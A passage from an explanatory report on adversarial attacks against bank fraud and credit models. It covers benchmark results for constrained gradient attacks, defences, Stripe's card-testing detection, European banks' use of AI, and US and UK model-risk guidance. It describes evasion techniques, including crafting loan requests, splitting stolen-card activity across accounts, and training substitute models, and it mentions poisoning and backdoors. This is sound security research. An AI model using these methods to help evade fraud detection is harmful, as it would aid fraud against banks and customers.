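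An attack that treats the fields as independent might lower the instalment to $310 and leave the rest alone. But $310 a month would not repay the loan in three years, so a simple check would reject the record. A borrower could not submit it anyway, because the lender calculates the instalment. The borrower can, however, ask for $9,200 instead of $10,000, which lowers the instalment to about $306 and keeps the record valid.

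Other rules are simpler. A borrower cannot have more open credit accounts than total accounts, an amount cannot be negative, and a field such as card type must have exactly one value. The last rule matters because models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a gradient attack can turn those numbers into fractions.

### Three ways to run the test

The main attack, called CAPGD, changes a record in ten gradient steps and may move each number by at most 0.1 standard deviations in total. Zeng, Bi and colleagues ran it on a small neural network in three ways:

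- **No constraints.** The attack changes any field, and every altered record counts.
- **Discarding afterwards.** The attack runs as before, and a checker then throws out the records that break a rule.
- **Constraints inside the attack.** After every step, the attack repairs the record. It recalculates the instalment, or sets the largest number in a category's row to 1 and the others to 0. A stricter version also freezes the fields that the attacker can't influence. A borrower can choose the amount, term, purpose and stated income, but can't edit a credit bureau's files.

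The researchers count "feasible flips", records that obey every rule and change the model's prediction. As in the 2021 study, a change in either direction counts.

| Data set | Records | Frauds or defaults | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments, 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% | none, because the publishers disguised the fields |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | one value per category, no negative amounts or counts |
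| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | instalment formula, account totals, one value per category |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | one value per category, ranges for amounts and places |

### PR-AUC

With so few frauds, ROC AUC can make a poor detector look excellent. Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and the model ranks 100 genuine payments above all the frauds and the other 9,880 below them. Its ROC AUC is 0.99, because each fraud outranks about 99% of genuine payments. But an analyst working down the list would check 100 genuine payments before seeing the first fraud.

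PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, captures this problem. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Researchers usually calculate the area by going down the ranking, noting the precision each time they reach a fraud, and averaging:

PR-AUC = (1/m) · Σ i / k_i

where m is the number of frauds and k_i is the rank of the i-th fraud on the list. In the example the first fraud has rank 101 and contributes 1/101, the second contributes 2/102, and the twentieth 20/120. The average is 0.09.

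A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of frauds in the data, so chance is about 0.2 on Lending Club and 0.006 on Sparkov. PR-AUC figures for different data sets are therefore not comparable. Without any attack, the network's PR-AUC is 0.308 on Lending Club, about 1.5 times chance, and 0.626 on Sparkov, about 100 times chance.

### From four successes to 2,832

The table shows the average number of feasible flips over three runs. Discarding invalid records gives the same count as the test without constraints, since both methods use the same altered records.

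| Data set | No constraints, or discarding afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack rarely produced a valid loan by accident, so a lender that discarded invalid records would find about four successes on Lending Club and might wrongly conclude that its model was safe. When the attack recalculated the instalment as it went, it found thousands of successes.

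The PR-AUC figures help to explain where each model's weakness lies.

| Data set | No attack | No constraints | Discarding afterwards | Repair | Repair, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On Sparkov, most of the damage came from impossible categories, so repairing them reversed most of it. On Lending Club, the rules made no difference. The attack did about as much harm as it could under every version of the rules that left the altered records in, since an exactly backwards ranking scores about 0.11 when a fifth of borrowers default.

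On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the attack produced almost no valid records, so discarding the invalid ones should have left almost nothing to score. Yet the figures in the discarding column match those without an attack to three decimal places, presumably because the researchers put the original records back. The column therefore measures ordinary performance, and Zeng, Bi and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of robustness.

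### Why the two data sets differ

Limiting the attacker to fields under their control cut the feasible flips on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3, but raised them on Lending Club. Zeng, Bi and colleagues attribute this to how far the fields the attacker controls overlap with those the model relies on. A borrower chooses the amount and term of the loan, which are good indicators of risk, and the instalment follows from them. An online thief controls the details of the payment but not the hundreds of figures that the payment processor adds. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers do not publish how heavily the model relied on each field.

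On Lending Club, the attack succeeded more often with limits on the attacker because more of the predictions it changed came from valid records. With repair alone, 2,071 of the changed predictions came from valid records. That was 73% of the total, so the attack changed about 2,830 predictions in all. With the limits, it also changed about 2,830, all from valid records. The limits probably removed the remaining rule violations by freezing fields such as the number of open accounts, which the repair step did not check.

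The Lending Club result depends on which fields the applicant is assumed to control. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant change income, debt-to-income ratio, two figures on revolving credit, the loan's purpose and the postcode, but not the amount or term. In their tuning test without such limits, the gradient attacks cut the neural network's ROC AUC from 0.90 to between 0.74 and 0.78. With the limits, it fell only to 0.87. A budget of 0.1 also allows different changes in the two studies. In theirs, it is a tenth of a field's whole range. For the share of a credit line in use, that would be around ten percentage points, against about 2.4 in FraudBench.

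It is also unclear whether requesting a smaller loan counts as an attack. A $9,200 loan may be easier to repay than a $10,000 one, but FraudBench keeps the same correct answer for both.

The small number on IEEE-CIS may understate the risk. Each categorical feature is encoded as a 1 and several zeros. If no entry can move by more than 0.1, the 1 stays at 0.9 or above and the zeros at 0.1 or below, so the repair step always restores the original category. A thief in this test therefore can't switch to another device or email provider, which a real thief can do in minutes.

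Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, attacked models trained on the same IEEE-CIS payments and allowed such switches, but only of card type, email domain and device type. The attack succeeded on nearly every payment against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Its success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, though that model was only 62% accurate before the attack. The models and data preparation differ from FraudBench's, so the studies are not directly comparable, but the 4.3 successes seem to result as much from the small budget as from the thief's limited control.

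### Which model looks safest

A bank choosing between models wants to know which one resists attack best. Zeng, Bi and colleagues compared the neural network with gradient boosting and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of logistic regression, gradient boosting and the network. They used Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, so it also works on gradient boosting. The table shows PR-AUC.

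| Model | IEEE-CIS, no constraints | IEEE-CIS, discarding | Lending Club, no constraints | Lending Club, discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS the order reverses completely, with the network first when the attack is unconstrained and last when impossible records are discarded. But after discarding, the network's scores are almost exactly its scores without an attack, so the first ranking largely measures robustness to impossible records and the second largely measures ordinary accuracy. A bank could not use either to choose a model. A useful comparison would build the constraints into the attack, which FraudBench did not do with Square Attack. It therefore gives no such result for gradient boosting on its own, although it included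 that model as a common choice in production.

The choice of attack can matter as much as the rules. On the 2013 card payments, gradient boosting kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions, lowered it to 0.002, about chance level. The researchers ran HopSkipJump only partially, and on gradient boosting alone, because it takes so much computing.

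### Three defences

The team applied the constraints and the attacker's limits when testing the defences, except on the 2013 card payments, which have no rules to enforce. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Data set | Undefended network | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
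| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three data sets with constraints, most of all on Lending Club. There and on IEEE-CIS, the trained network even scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network had without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues saw a much larger effect. After adversarial training against the same attack, their transformer had a ROC AUC of 0.905 on genuine applications and 0.980 on attacked ones. They attribute this to the attack's fixed size, which shifts the altered records in a way that a model can learn to recognise. Their published figures suggest a further reason. The model recognised exactly the same share of good borrowers with and without the attack, so the test evidently altered only the defaulters' applications, and any sign of tampering identified a defaulter. A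 real lender would also see good borrowers who round up their income and defaulters who changed nothing.

DeepFool, an attack that makes the smallest change needed to alter a model's decision, leaves less of a trace. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained and tested the transformer on DeepFool, it scored 0.907, about the same as on genuine applications. That score is probably a fairer estimate of what adversarial training can do.

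Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It did not help on any data set, and it made results much worse on Sparkov. The attack moves a value by no more than 0.1 standard deviations, so it rarely produces an outlier for clipping to catch. Clipping mostly changes genuine extremes, such as very large payments, which may be one of the best signs of fraud.

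The ensemble was the best choice on the 2013 card payments, but it was far worse than the undefended network on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov and no real improvement on Lending Club. The researchers do not explain how they ran a gradient attack against an ensemble that includes a tree model. However, the ensemble did nearly as badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov under unconstrained Square Attack, which uses no gradients, scoring 0.063 and 0.074, so its weakness there is probably real.

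### Earlier tests with constraints

Building constraints into an attack was not new in 2026. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, introduced CAPGD for exactly this purpose. They distinguish four types of constraint: fields the attacker can't change, upper and lower bounds, the type of value a field can hold, and relationships between fields. The attack follows the gradient of

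L′ = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where L is the model's loss and each penalty measures how far the record x is from satisfying the constraint ω. After each step, a repair operator overwrites any field that the others determine, as FraudBench does with the instalment. FraudBench evidently ran CAPGD without these parts in its unconstrained test, since only 0.1% of the resulting Lending Club records were valid.

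The 2024 results had already shown that a weak attack can make a model look robust. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only bad loans that the model had recognised, where an error costs the lender money. Before any attack, five neural networks recognised between 66% and 70% of bad loans, and two older gradient attacks barely changed these figures. CAPGD lowered them to between 0.2% and 27% for four of the five.

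*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended this to more than 200 models on five data sets, including Lending Club. It counts an invalid record as a failed attack and restores the original. Under attack, TabTransformer recognised 7.9% of bad loans with ordinary training and 70.3% with adversarial training. After adversarial training, TabNet recognised no bad loans, even without an attack. *TabularBench* also found that, for models with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks had no relation to robustness to realistic ones.

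Many other studies of tabular models pay little attention to whether their adversarial examples could occur in real data. A systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), cites a study in which up to 99% of the generated samples broke the data's rules.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that gives unrealistic records less weight instead of discarding them. The tool measures how far each altered record is from the original. Records within a threshold distance count in full, and beyond it their weight falls gradually, reaching 0.1 at twice the threshold. But the validity checks cover only categories, and they penalize only records already past the threshold. The loan with the impossible $310 instalment would count in full. The paper tests the tool on network intrusion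 data, not on payments.

### A fraud model tested only with noise

New fraud models are still being tested without validity rules. *Graph–Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (Komarov, 2026) describes a detector for corporate payments that combines a network of accounts with a transformer that reads each account's transfers in order. Komarov tested its robustness with perturbations in the style of the fast gradient sign method, but describes no check on whether the altered transfers were possible. He had trained the detector with the same kind of perturbation at half the strength.

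At the largest shift, the detector was still 89.2% accurate, compared with 76.4% for the next-best model. But only 4.8% of the transfers in the data are fraudulent, so a program that never flagged a transfer would be 95.2% accurate. A detector could be 89.2% accurate whether it caught nearly every fraud or none. Komarov reports precision and recall, but not under attack.

### Cost, sample size and sequences

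Zeng, Bi and colleagues measure an attack by how much it changes the input values, not by what the changes cost the attacker, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Raising a stated income by a tenth of a standard deviation may cost nothing if the lender doesn't check it, while a new device costs money.

Kireev and colleagues put a price on each change the attacker made and subtracted the total from what the attacker would gain. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. With a $10 budget, the attack succeeded on 45% of the payments that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three models. The success rate rose to 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.

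Their form of adversarial training stopped profitable attacks as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. On home loans, misjudging the attacker's aims could even increase the attacker's profit. Removing every field the attacker could change made the models immune to these attacks but lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans.

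FraudBench's samples are also small. It uses a tenth of each data set and tests on a fifth of that. For the 2013 card payments, this leaves about 5,700 test payments, of which about ten are frauds. The network's PR-AUC on this data set had a standard deviation of 0.19 over the three runs, so the differences between defences mean little.

Every model in FraudBench scores one record at a time, and TabularBench has no models that read a transaction history either, so neither benchmark can show how effective an attack on a recurrent network or transformer would remain if the attacker could only add events to the end of the history. Rules for attacks on transaction histories would also have to cover the order of events.

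## Attacks on live payment systems, and the models banks now use

The attacks on transaction models described so far were experiments on detectors that researchers had trained or rebuilt offline. Most public information about live systems comes from what payment companies and supervisors choose to publish. The payment company Stripe has described its fight against card fraud since 2022, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has reported on their use of AI and their cyber incidents. These accounts describe no case in which someone crafted transactions to fool a bank's neural network.

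That is weak evidence that it has never happened. A borrower who fooled a credit model and then stopped paying would look like any other defaulter unless the bank reviewed the purchases. With stolen cards, the company often learns of a fraud only when the cardholder complains. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, says in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that these complaints take days or months to arrive. By then it may be impossible to tell whether a payment got through by luck or by design. A bank that found such a case would also have reasons to keep quiet, because publishing it would show other criminals what works. These explanations are inferences, not based on any bank's statement.

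### Card testing

Card testing is the closest thing on record to an adversarial attack on a live payment system. Criminals who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work, so they run a program that tries a tiny payment with each one, or tries to save it as a payment method on a website. They sell the cards that go through or use them for larger purchases. Stripe described a wave of these attacks between February and August 2022. At the peak it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day, and attempts had risen more than a hundredfold since 2019. Shops pay a network fee for every attempt, and the fees can bankrupt a small shop within hours.

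A card tester wants to know whether a card is live and doesn't need to learn which transactions the fraud model blocks. The tests still have to get past a fraud model, and each one returns an approval or refusal, the same feedback that trained the simulated attacker FRAUD-RLA. Refusals matter less to the tester, who expects some of the cards on the list to be dead.

In 2022, Stripe responded by adding dozens of limits on request rates, which blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year, and a model that scores individual transactions. Stripe says its 2022 measures halved the number of successful attacks without blocking more legitimate payments. The model was difficult to train because the card networks don't supply labels for card testing, so Stripe had to work out for itself which past payments had been tests.

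### Stripe's payment model

In May 2025, Stripe announced a transformer trained on tens of billions of payments. The model turns each payment into an embedding, which Sands compares to a latitude and longitude. According to Sands, the first version learned by filling in hidden parts of the data, as Revolut's model does. A further stage of training moved the embeddings of similar payments closer together and those of odd ones further apart.

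The input includes the recent history of the card, the device and the merchant, covering either the last few minutes or a set number of payments. In Sands's example, a purchase in Boston is unremarkable by itself but suspicious if the cardholder has just used the card at home in Palo Alto. A later version compresses each history into a few vectors, because averaging over a long history can hide subtle abuse.

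This design suits card testing because the tests are hard to recognise one at a time. A large shop may take hundreds of thousands of payments, including a few hundred tests of 30 or 50 cents, each of which could be a genuine small purchase. But the tests are nearly identical and arrive at regular intervals, so their embeddings cluster away from those of the shop's usual customers. A small classifier on top of the model can then block them within the tens of milliseconds that a card payment allows.

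Stripe also stores the embeddings so that its teams can add them as inputs to its hundreds of existing models. As with Revolut's shared network, one flaw could therefore affect several decisions, though Stripe has not described such a case.

### What the rise from 59% to 97% means

Sands says the new model raised the share of card-testing attacks that Stripe detected at large merchants from 59% to 97%. Stripe announced this as a 64% increase, which is the 38-point rise relative to the original 59%. The share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%, about one-fourteenth of its earlier level.

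The figure depends on how Stripe decided what counted as an attack. Sands says in the interview that the company first used its new foundation model internally to label likely card tests, had experts check the labels, and then trained its older model on them. The older model improved a great deal. So part of the foundation model's contribution was better labels, which could have been used to train any model.

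The detection rate also covers only the attacks that have been labelled. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks, and the model and the experts together identify 800 of them. A detector that catches 776 of those 800 has a measured detection rate of 97%, but its real rate is 78%. Attacks unlike any the company has labelled before are the most likely to be missing from the count, and an adversary would try to design attacks of that kind.

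The announcement doesn't give a false alarm rate either. If a shop takes 300,000 payments, of which 300 are tests, a detector that catches 97% of the tests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate payments would flag 291 tests and about 300 legitimate payments. About half the blocked payments would then come from real customers.

The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Stripe had released only limited performance data. The more detailed figures, for other tasks such as currency conversion, showed the new model performing about as well as the older systems or slightly worse. The site also reported outside doubts about how the model would handle criminals who adapt. Paolo Baldriga, who advises the consultancy Bain on AI, warned that years of outdated fraud patterns could skew its predictions. Katharine Wooller of the technology supplier Softcat raised the risk of data poisoning. Asked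 about criminals using AI, Stripe's co-founder John Collison moved on to new AI businesses.

Sands also says that online shopping fraud rose by about 15% in a year across the industry, while the rate of disputed payments at businesses on Stripe fell by 17%. This comparison supports her claim only loosely, because the two numbers measure different things and the businesses that choose Stripe may differ from the rest.

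### A detector that changes during the attack

Unlike FRAUD-RLA's targets, Stripe's fraud product, Radar, adjusts its threshold, the risk score at which it blocks a payment. When scores start to climb in one part of a merchant's traffic, such as payments from an unfamiliar country, Radar lowers the threshold there. An attacker who sends many similar payments therefore lowers the threshold while trying to find it.

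Radar can also ask for an extra check with the bank that issued the card, usually a code or a confirmation on the cardholder's phone. Sands says this cut fraud by 30% on average among US shoppers, because honest buyers complete the check and thieves can't. A thief still learns something from the refusal, but changing the amount or time of a payment doesn't get around a check that depends on having the victim's phone.

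Criminals have adapted to avoid detection for longer, and one person may now open several accounts and divide stolen-card activity among them (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, 2026). This kind of evasion requires only a guess that the detector groups payments by account, with no substitute model or gradient. To counter it, Radar compares devices, internet addresses and email domains across the Stripe network. Bakouch gives no newer detection rate for card testing, so it is unclear whether the 97% rate has held.

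### What the large European banks run

Most banks use simpler models than Stripe, a payment company with an unusually large network. Headline figures on AI adoption can give the opposite impression because they cover far more than models of transaction histories. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by an ECB representative on the supervisory board. In a later speech, reported in the Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, ECB president Christine Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten already use generative AI. Machado mentions programming, contract review and customer support among the main new uses.

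Supervisors held workshops with 13 banks in 2025. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that these banks mainly used decision-tree models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. They caution that the sample is too small to represent the whole sector.

The annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), adds that ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. It puts these groups at about 67% and 26%, respectively, of all the large banks that report each use in live operation. If those shares are accurate, about 15 of the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises use AI for credit scoring and about 38 use it for fraud detection. The number that score borrowers with a neural network must be smaller.

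The credit default contest's results on gradient boosting therefore matter more to most of these banks than its results on recurrent networks. In that contest, attacks on boosting models succeeded when the attacker also had a boosting model.

The workshops also show where people review a model's score before the bank acts on it. Staff make most credit decisions with the model's support, but some banks approve small retail loans automatically, so no one would review the crafted history of a borrower applying for one. Fraud models raise alerts in real time for investigators to follow up, but a successful evasion attack raises no alert.

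None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment. This slows any poisoning, because planted transactions have no effect until the next retraining. The model also stays fixed between retrainings, as FRAUD-RLA's targets did. According to the ECB, few banks had explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure, and only a few applied data management standards adapted to AI in practice. A bank would have to look for tampered records as part of its data management.

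### Pretrained models of customer histories

Banks and payment companies, including Nubank, Revolut and Visa, have published several larger models since 2025. The British online bank Starling announced in October 2026 that it had trained a model on 15 billion of its transactions and would deploy it in 2027. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) reviews these models and notes that none of the four companies has released its trained weights or tested its model on public data. Because outsiders can't obtain the models, they can't attack them, but they can't check how robust the models are either.

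Burakov published EventGPT, an open alternative, in November 2026. Burakov trained it on a public set of anonymised records from 100,224 bank clients, with 38.8 million transactions and 66.3 million location signals. The model is small, with 22.9 million parameters, and trains in about two hours on a single mid-range graphics processor.

The network is trained to predict the next event in a customer's history. Each event is converted into a short sequence of tokens for its type, the time since the previous event, and details such as the amount. One part of the network condenses each event into a vector. A second part processes these vectors in order and produces a summary of the customer after each event. A third part uses the summary to predict the next event's tokens one at a time.

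A bank could use the result in two ways. The first needs no labelled examples. To estimate how likely a customer is to make a particular kind of transaction, the program multiplies two of the network's probabilities:

score = P(type) · P(subtype | type, time gap)

If the network gives a transaction type a probability of 0.10 and a subtype within it 0.20, the score is their product, 0.02. These scores predicted whether a customer would make each of five kinds of transaction for the first time in the following month, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 to 0.92. Gradient boosting on 114 hand-made summary figures needed 10,000 to 300,000 labelled examples to match the scores on four of the five kinds, and was still behind on the fifth. A simple statistical rule that also needs no labels, based on which kinds of event tend to follow each other and how active the customer is, reached 0.79 to 0.88.

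A bank can also store the embedding, the network's last summary of the customer, and train a small classifier on it for each question the bank wants to answer. Burakov tested this by predicting which clients would take up each of four bank products. The table shows the average ROC AUC over five groups of test clients.

| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting on hand-made figures | 0.808 |
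| EventGPT's embedding alone | 0.787 |
| EventGPT with customer profile and event counts | 0.804 |
| Average of the rankings in the first and third rows | 0.824 |

The new kind of model does slightly worse than the old one on its own, but the two work best together. About three-quarters of the gain comes from EventGPT, and the rest from the profile and counts. A bank that combined them would make an attacker's task harder, since the purchases that change a network's output are often not the ones that change a boosting model's.

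### How crafted events might affect such a model

Burakov's main results do not include a test against crafted events, and the data contain no labelled frauds or defaults. Revolut's test with missing events did not involve an attacker either. The closest published test of a network that predicts a customer's next transaction is the Milan group's from 2022, but no attacker in it had a copy of the transformer itself.

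EventGPT's design suggests a possible attack, though this is inferred from the design and not from an experiment. The standard window holds about 250 events, so a customer who added that many would push out everything older except the profile, which the program keeps at the front. Counts over the full history would still include the old events, which is another reason to combine the two kinds of model.

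The effect of changing a purchase's time would depend on how long after the first event in the window it happens. The network places events on a logarithmic scale of time since that first event, so a day's difference amounts to 44 units between the first and second day but only 0.09 units after nearly two years. For a customer with a long history, delaying a purchase by a day would hardly change its position, but it would still change the separate token for the gap since the previous event.

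Burakov notes that an analyst can append a hypothetical event to a customer's history and see how the predictions change. He warns that this does not estimate what would happen if somebody caused the event, because the predictions only reflect what customers with such histories tend to do. This limitation doesn't matter to an attacker, who wants to change the prediction rather than the customer's behavior. An attacker with access to the model who tries out events in this way is running the greedy search that won the credit default contest.

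The network can also generate plausible future events, as the language model in the 2021 sampling attack did. Its generated months had the right number of transactions on average, 15.5 per customer. But only 46% of those transactions matched the customer's actual next month by type, compared with 55% when the customer's previous month was repeated. A thief who can read the victim's history might therefore do better to copy past transactions than to generate new ones.

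Burakov suggests that a bank could use the same ability to flag unusual behaviour, based on the probability that the network gives to a customer's recent events. Burakov had no labelled frauds to test this on.

### What a shared model would give an attacker

Anyone can download EventGPT's code and weights. The weights are nearly useless for attacking another bank, because the tokens are one bank's internal codes. A code for a transaction type at one bank means nothing at the next, and the amount bins follow the spread of one bank's payments. Only the time tokens carry over. The program computes them from the gap Δs in seconds as

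token = ⌊8 · ln(1 + Δs/8)⌋

so an hour is token 48 and a day is token 74 at any bank. Another bank would therefore rerun the code on its own customers' data, as Burakov recommends, and end up with different weights.

The code could still help an attacker who had stolen a bank's records. The attacker could train a substitute with the same structure as the bank's model in two hours on one processor, and most of that training needs no record of who defaulted. The attackers in the 2021 study, by contrast, trained theirs on labelled outcomes.

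A model that several banks actually shared would be a greater risk. Burakov mentions one trained on data from thousands of North American institutions, which uses the text descriptions of transactions instead of internal codes. Because words mean the same at every bank, one set of weights could work at many of them. Attacks would probably transfer between banks too, since an attacker with access through one bank would have a very close substitute for the model at another. This is an inference from experiments on much smaller networks, where attacks worked best when the substitute resembled the target. Each bank would also add its own final layers, which might make attacks transfer less well.

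Stealing a model may also be getting easier. Lagarde pointed out that the latest AI models complete every step of a simulated 32-step cyberattack that models from late 2025 could only partly complete. If break-ins become easier, keeping a model secret protects a bank less. The banks in the workshops mostly built their own models but often hosted them with outside cloud providers, so the model an attacker wants may be stored outside the bank.

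### Deceiving the customer instead

Many criminals may not need to fool a model, because they can persuade a customer to send them money. The payment then comes from the customer's own device and usual internet address, and the customer can pass every check, including the extra confirmation that stops a card thief. Better authentication should push criminals toward this kind of fraud. Kenny Wolf, who leads Stripe's core payments business, says in Stripe's *Product roadmap* (2026) that bank payment methods often have less fraud than cards because they verify the buyer more strongly.

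The figures from 2025 and 2026 support this view only indirectly. At the companies Stripe serves, the fastest-growing abuse avoids the payment decision. Abuse of free trials more than doubled in six months, and Bakouch reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people with several accounts. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that malicious actions caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of those did little damage. About a fifth of the incidents began with outside suppliers. But the ECB counted cyber incidents, which would not include a crafted purchase that passed as genuine. None of these figures measures how much money customers lost through deception.

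There is also evidence that some criminals respond to the models. Card testers hide their payments in the traffic of large shops and divide them among accounts, and the frauds that Amazon's FraudFox learns from cluster near its threshold. A bank could check its own records for similar clustering. If the frauds that customers later reported scored just under the blocking threshold far more often than honest payments of similar size, someone was probably searching for that threshold.

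## What bank supervisors and laws require

Banks in the United States, Britain and the European Union work under rules or guidance on testing their models. The American and British texts cover models that are wrong or that staff use wrongly, but not attempts to fool a model. The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples, but that part of the Act will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027 and does not cover fraud detection.

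### American guidance since 2011

From 2011 to 2026, the main American text was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote it to reduce model risk, the harm caused when a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate each one, and review every model at least once a year.

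The letter did not discuss attackers, but two of its recommendations would have helped against them. One was sensitivity analysis, in which a bank changes the inputs slightly and looks for unexpectedly large changes in the output. The other was to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin to the banks the OCC supervises, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

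Under the new guidance, validation has three parts. The bank assesses whether the model's design and data make sense, compares its predictions with what later happened, and monitors changes in customers, products or markets. The agencies want reviewers who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. They no longer ask for a yearly review, and they accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

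The inventory should contain enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. The agencies count shared data and methods as part of the combined risk. Revolut's pretrained network, which serves six tasks, is an example of such sharing.

The agencies accept that a bank's model supplier may withhold its code, data and method. They still expect the bank to learn what it can about the design and the training data, validate the model or pay someone else to do so, and compare its predictions with outcomes. These steps are reasonable protection against a poor model but would do little against a backdoor, which ordinary tests do not reveal.

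The guidance deals with error throughout. The agencies use "misuse" to mean a bank applying a model outside its intended purpose. They no longer mention sensitivity analysis or control over code changes, so the new guidance offers less protection against manipulation than the old.

The guidance also has little force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. A bank that ignored obvious attacks on its lending model might fall under that exception, but the agencies give no examples.

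### Generative models and the OCC's framework

The April guidance covers machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and agents, so it covers a recurrent network trained only to predict default. It is less clear about newer designs, such as a small default classifier that a bank trains on EventGPT's embeddings. The agencies do not explain whether such a classifier counts as generative. Its purpose suggests that it doesn't, but most of the parameters involved come from a generative model.

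On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners to use with generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", a term that an executive order introduced in October for AI in general. OCC (2026) lists credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses that examiners may review. The framework has sixteen components, including data governance, testing and cybersecurity.

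The OCC's framework suggests stronger controls where a failure or misuse could do more harm, however simple or advanced the technology is. This principle suits transaction models well. A small model that approves loans automatically would need closer attention than a much larger one that only helps staff draft letters. But the framework creates no new requirements, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it.

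Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes a risk report in which the OCC names data poisoning and cybersecurity threats among the problems of more advanced AI. The guidance that banks use to validate their models contains neither term. In April the agencies promised to ask the industry about model risk and AI, which would be the natural occasion to address these threats in the guidance.

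In 2026 the American agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third parties, which they thought banks had applied too uniformly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the draft ties the depth of a bank's checks to the assessed risk of each supplier, and accepts that some risk will remain where a bank has few alternatives. Comments closed on 16 November. Under the draft, a bank could examine the supplier of a default model much more closely than the supplier of its office furniture. But if it judged the model by accuracy alone, it would rate a supplier that had planted a backdoor as low-risk.

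### The British principles

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Those banks have to follow it for every model that informs a business decision, including fraud and credit models, whatever the technology.

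The Prudential Regulation Authority has since revised the statement, and in August 2026 its online rulebook carried notices that the updated version was on the Bank of England's website. The 2023 text shows the structure of the British approach, but some of its wording may be out of date.

That text requires more than the new American guidance. A senior manager is accountable for how the bank manages its models, and the bank has to assess itself against the principles every year. Developers and validators must have separate reporting lines. The inventory records each model's purpose, its limits, the findings of its last validation and the links between models. For a model it buys in, the bank must confirm that someone has validated it to the bank's own standard and check its performance on the bank's own outcomes.

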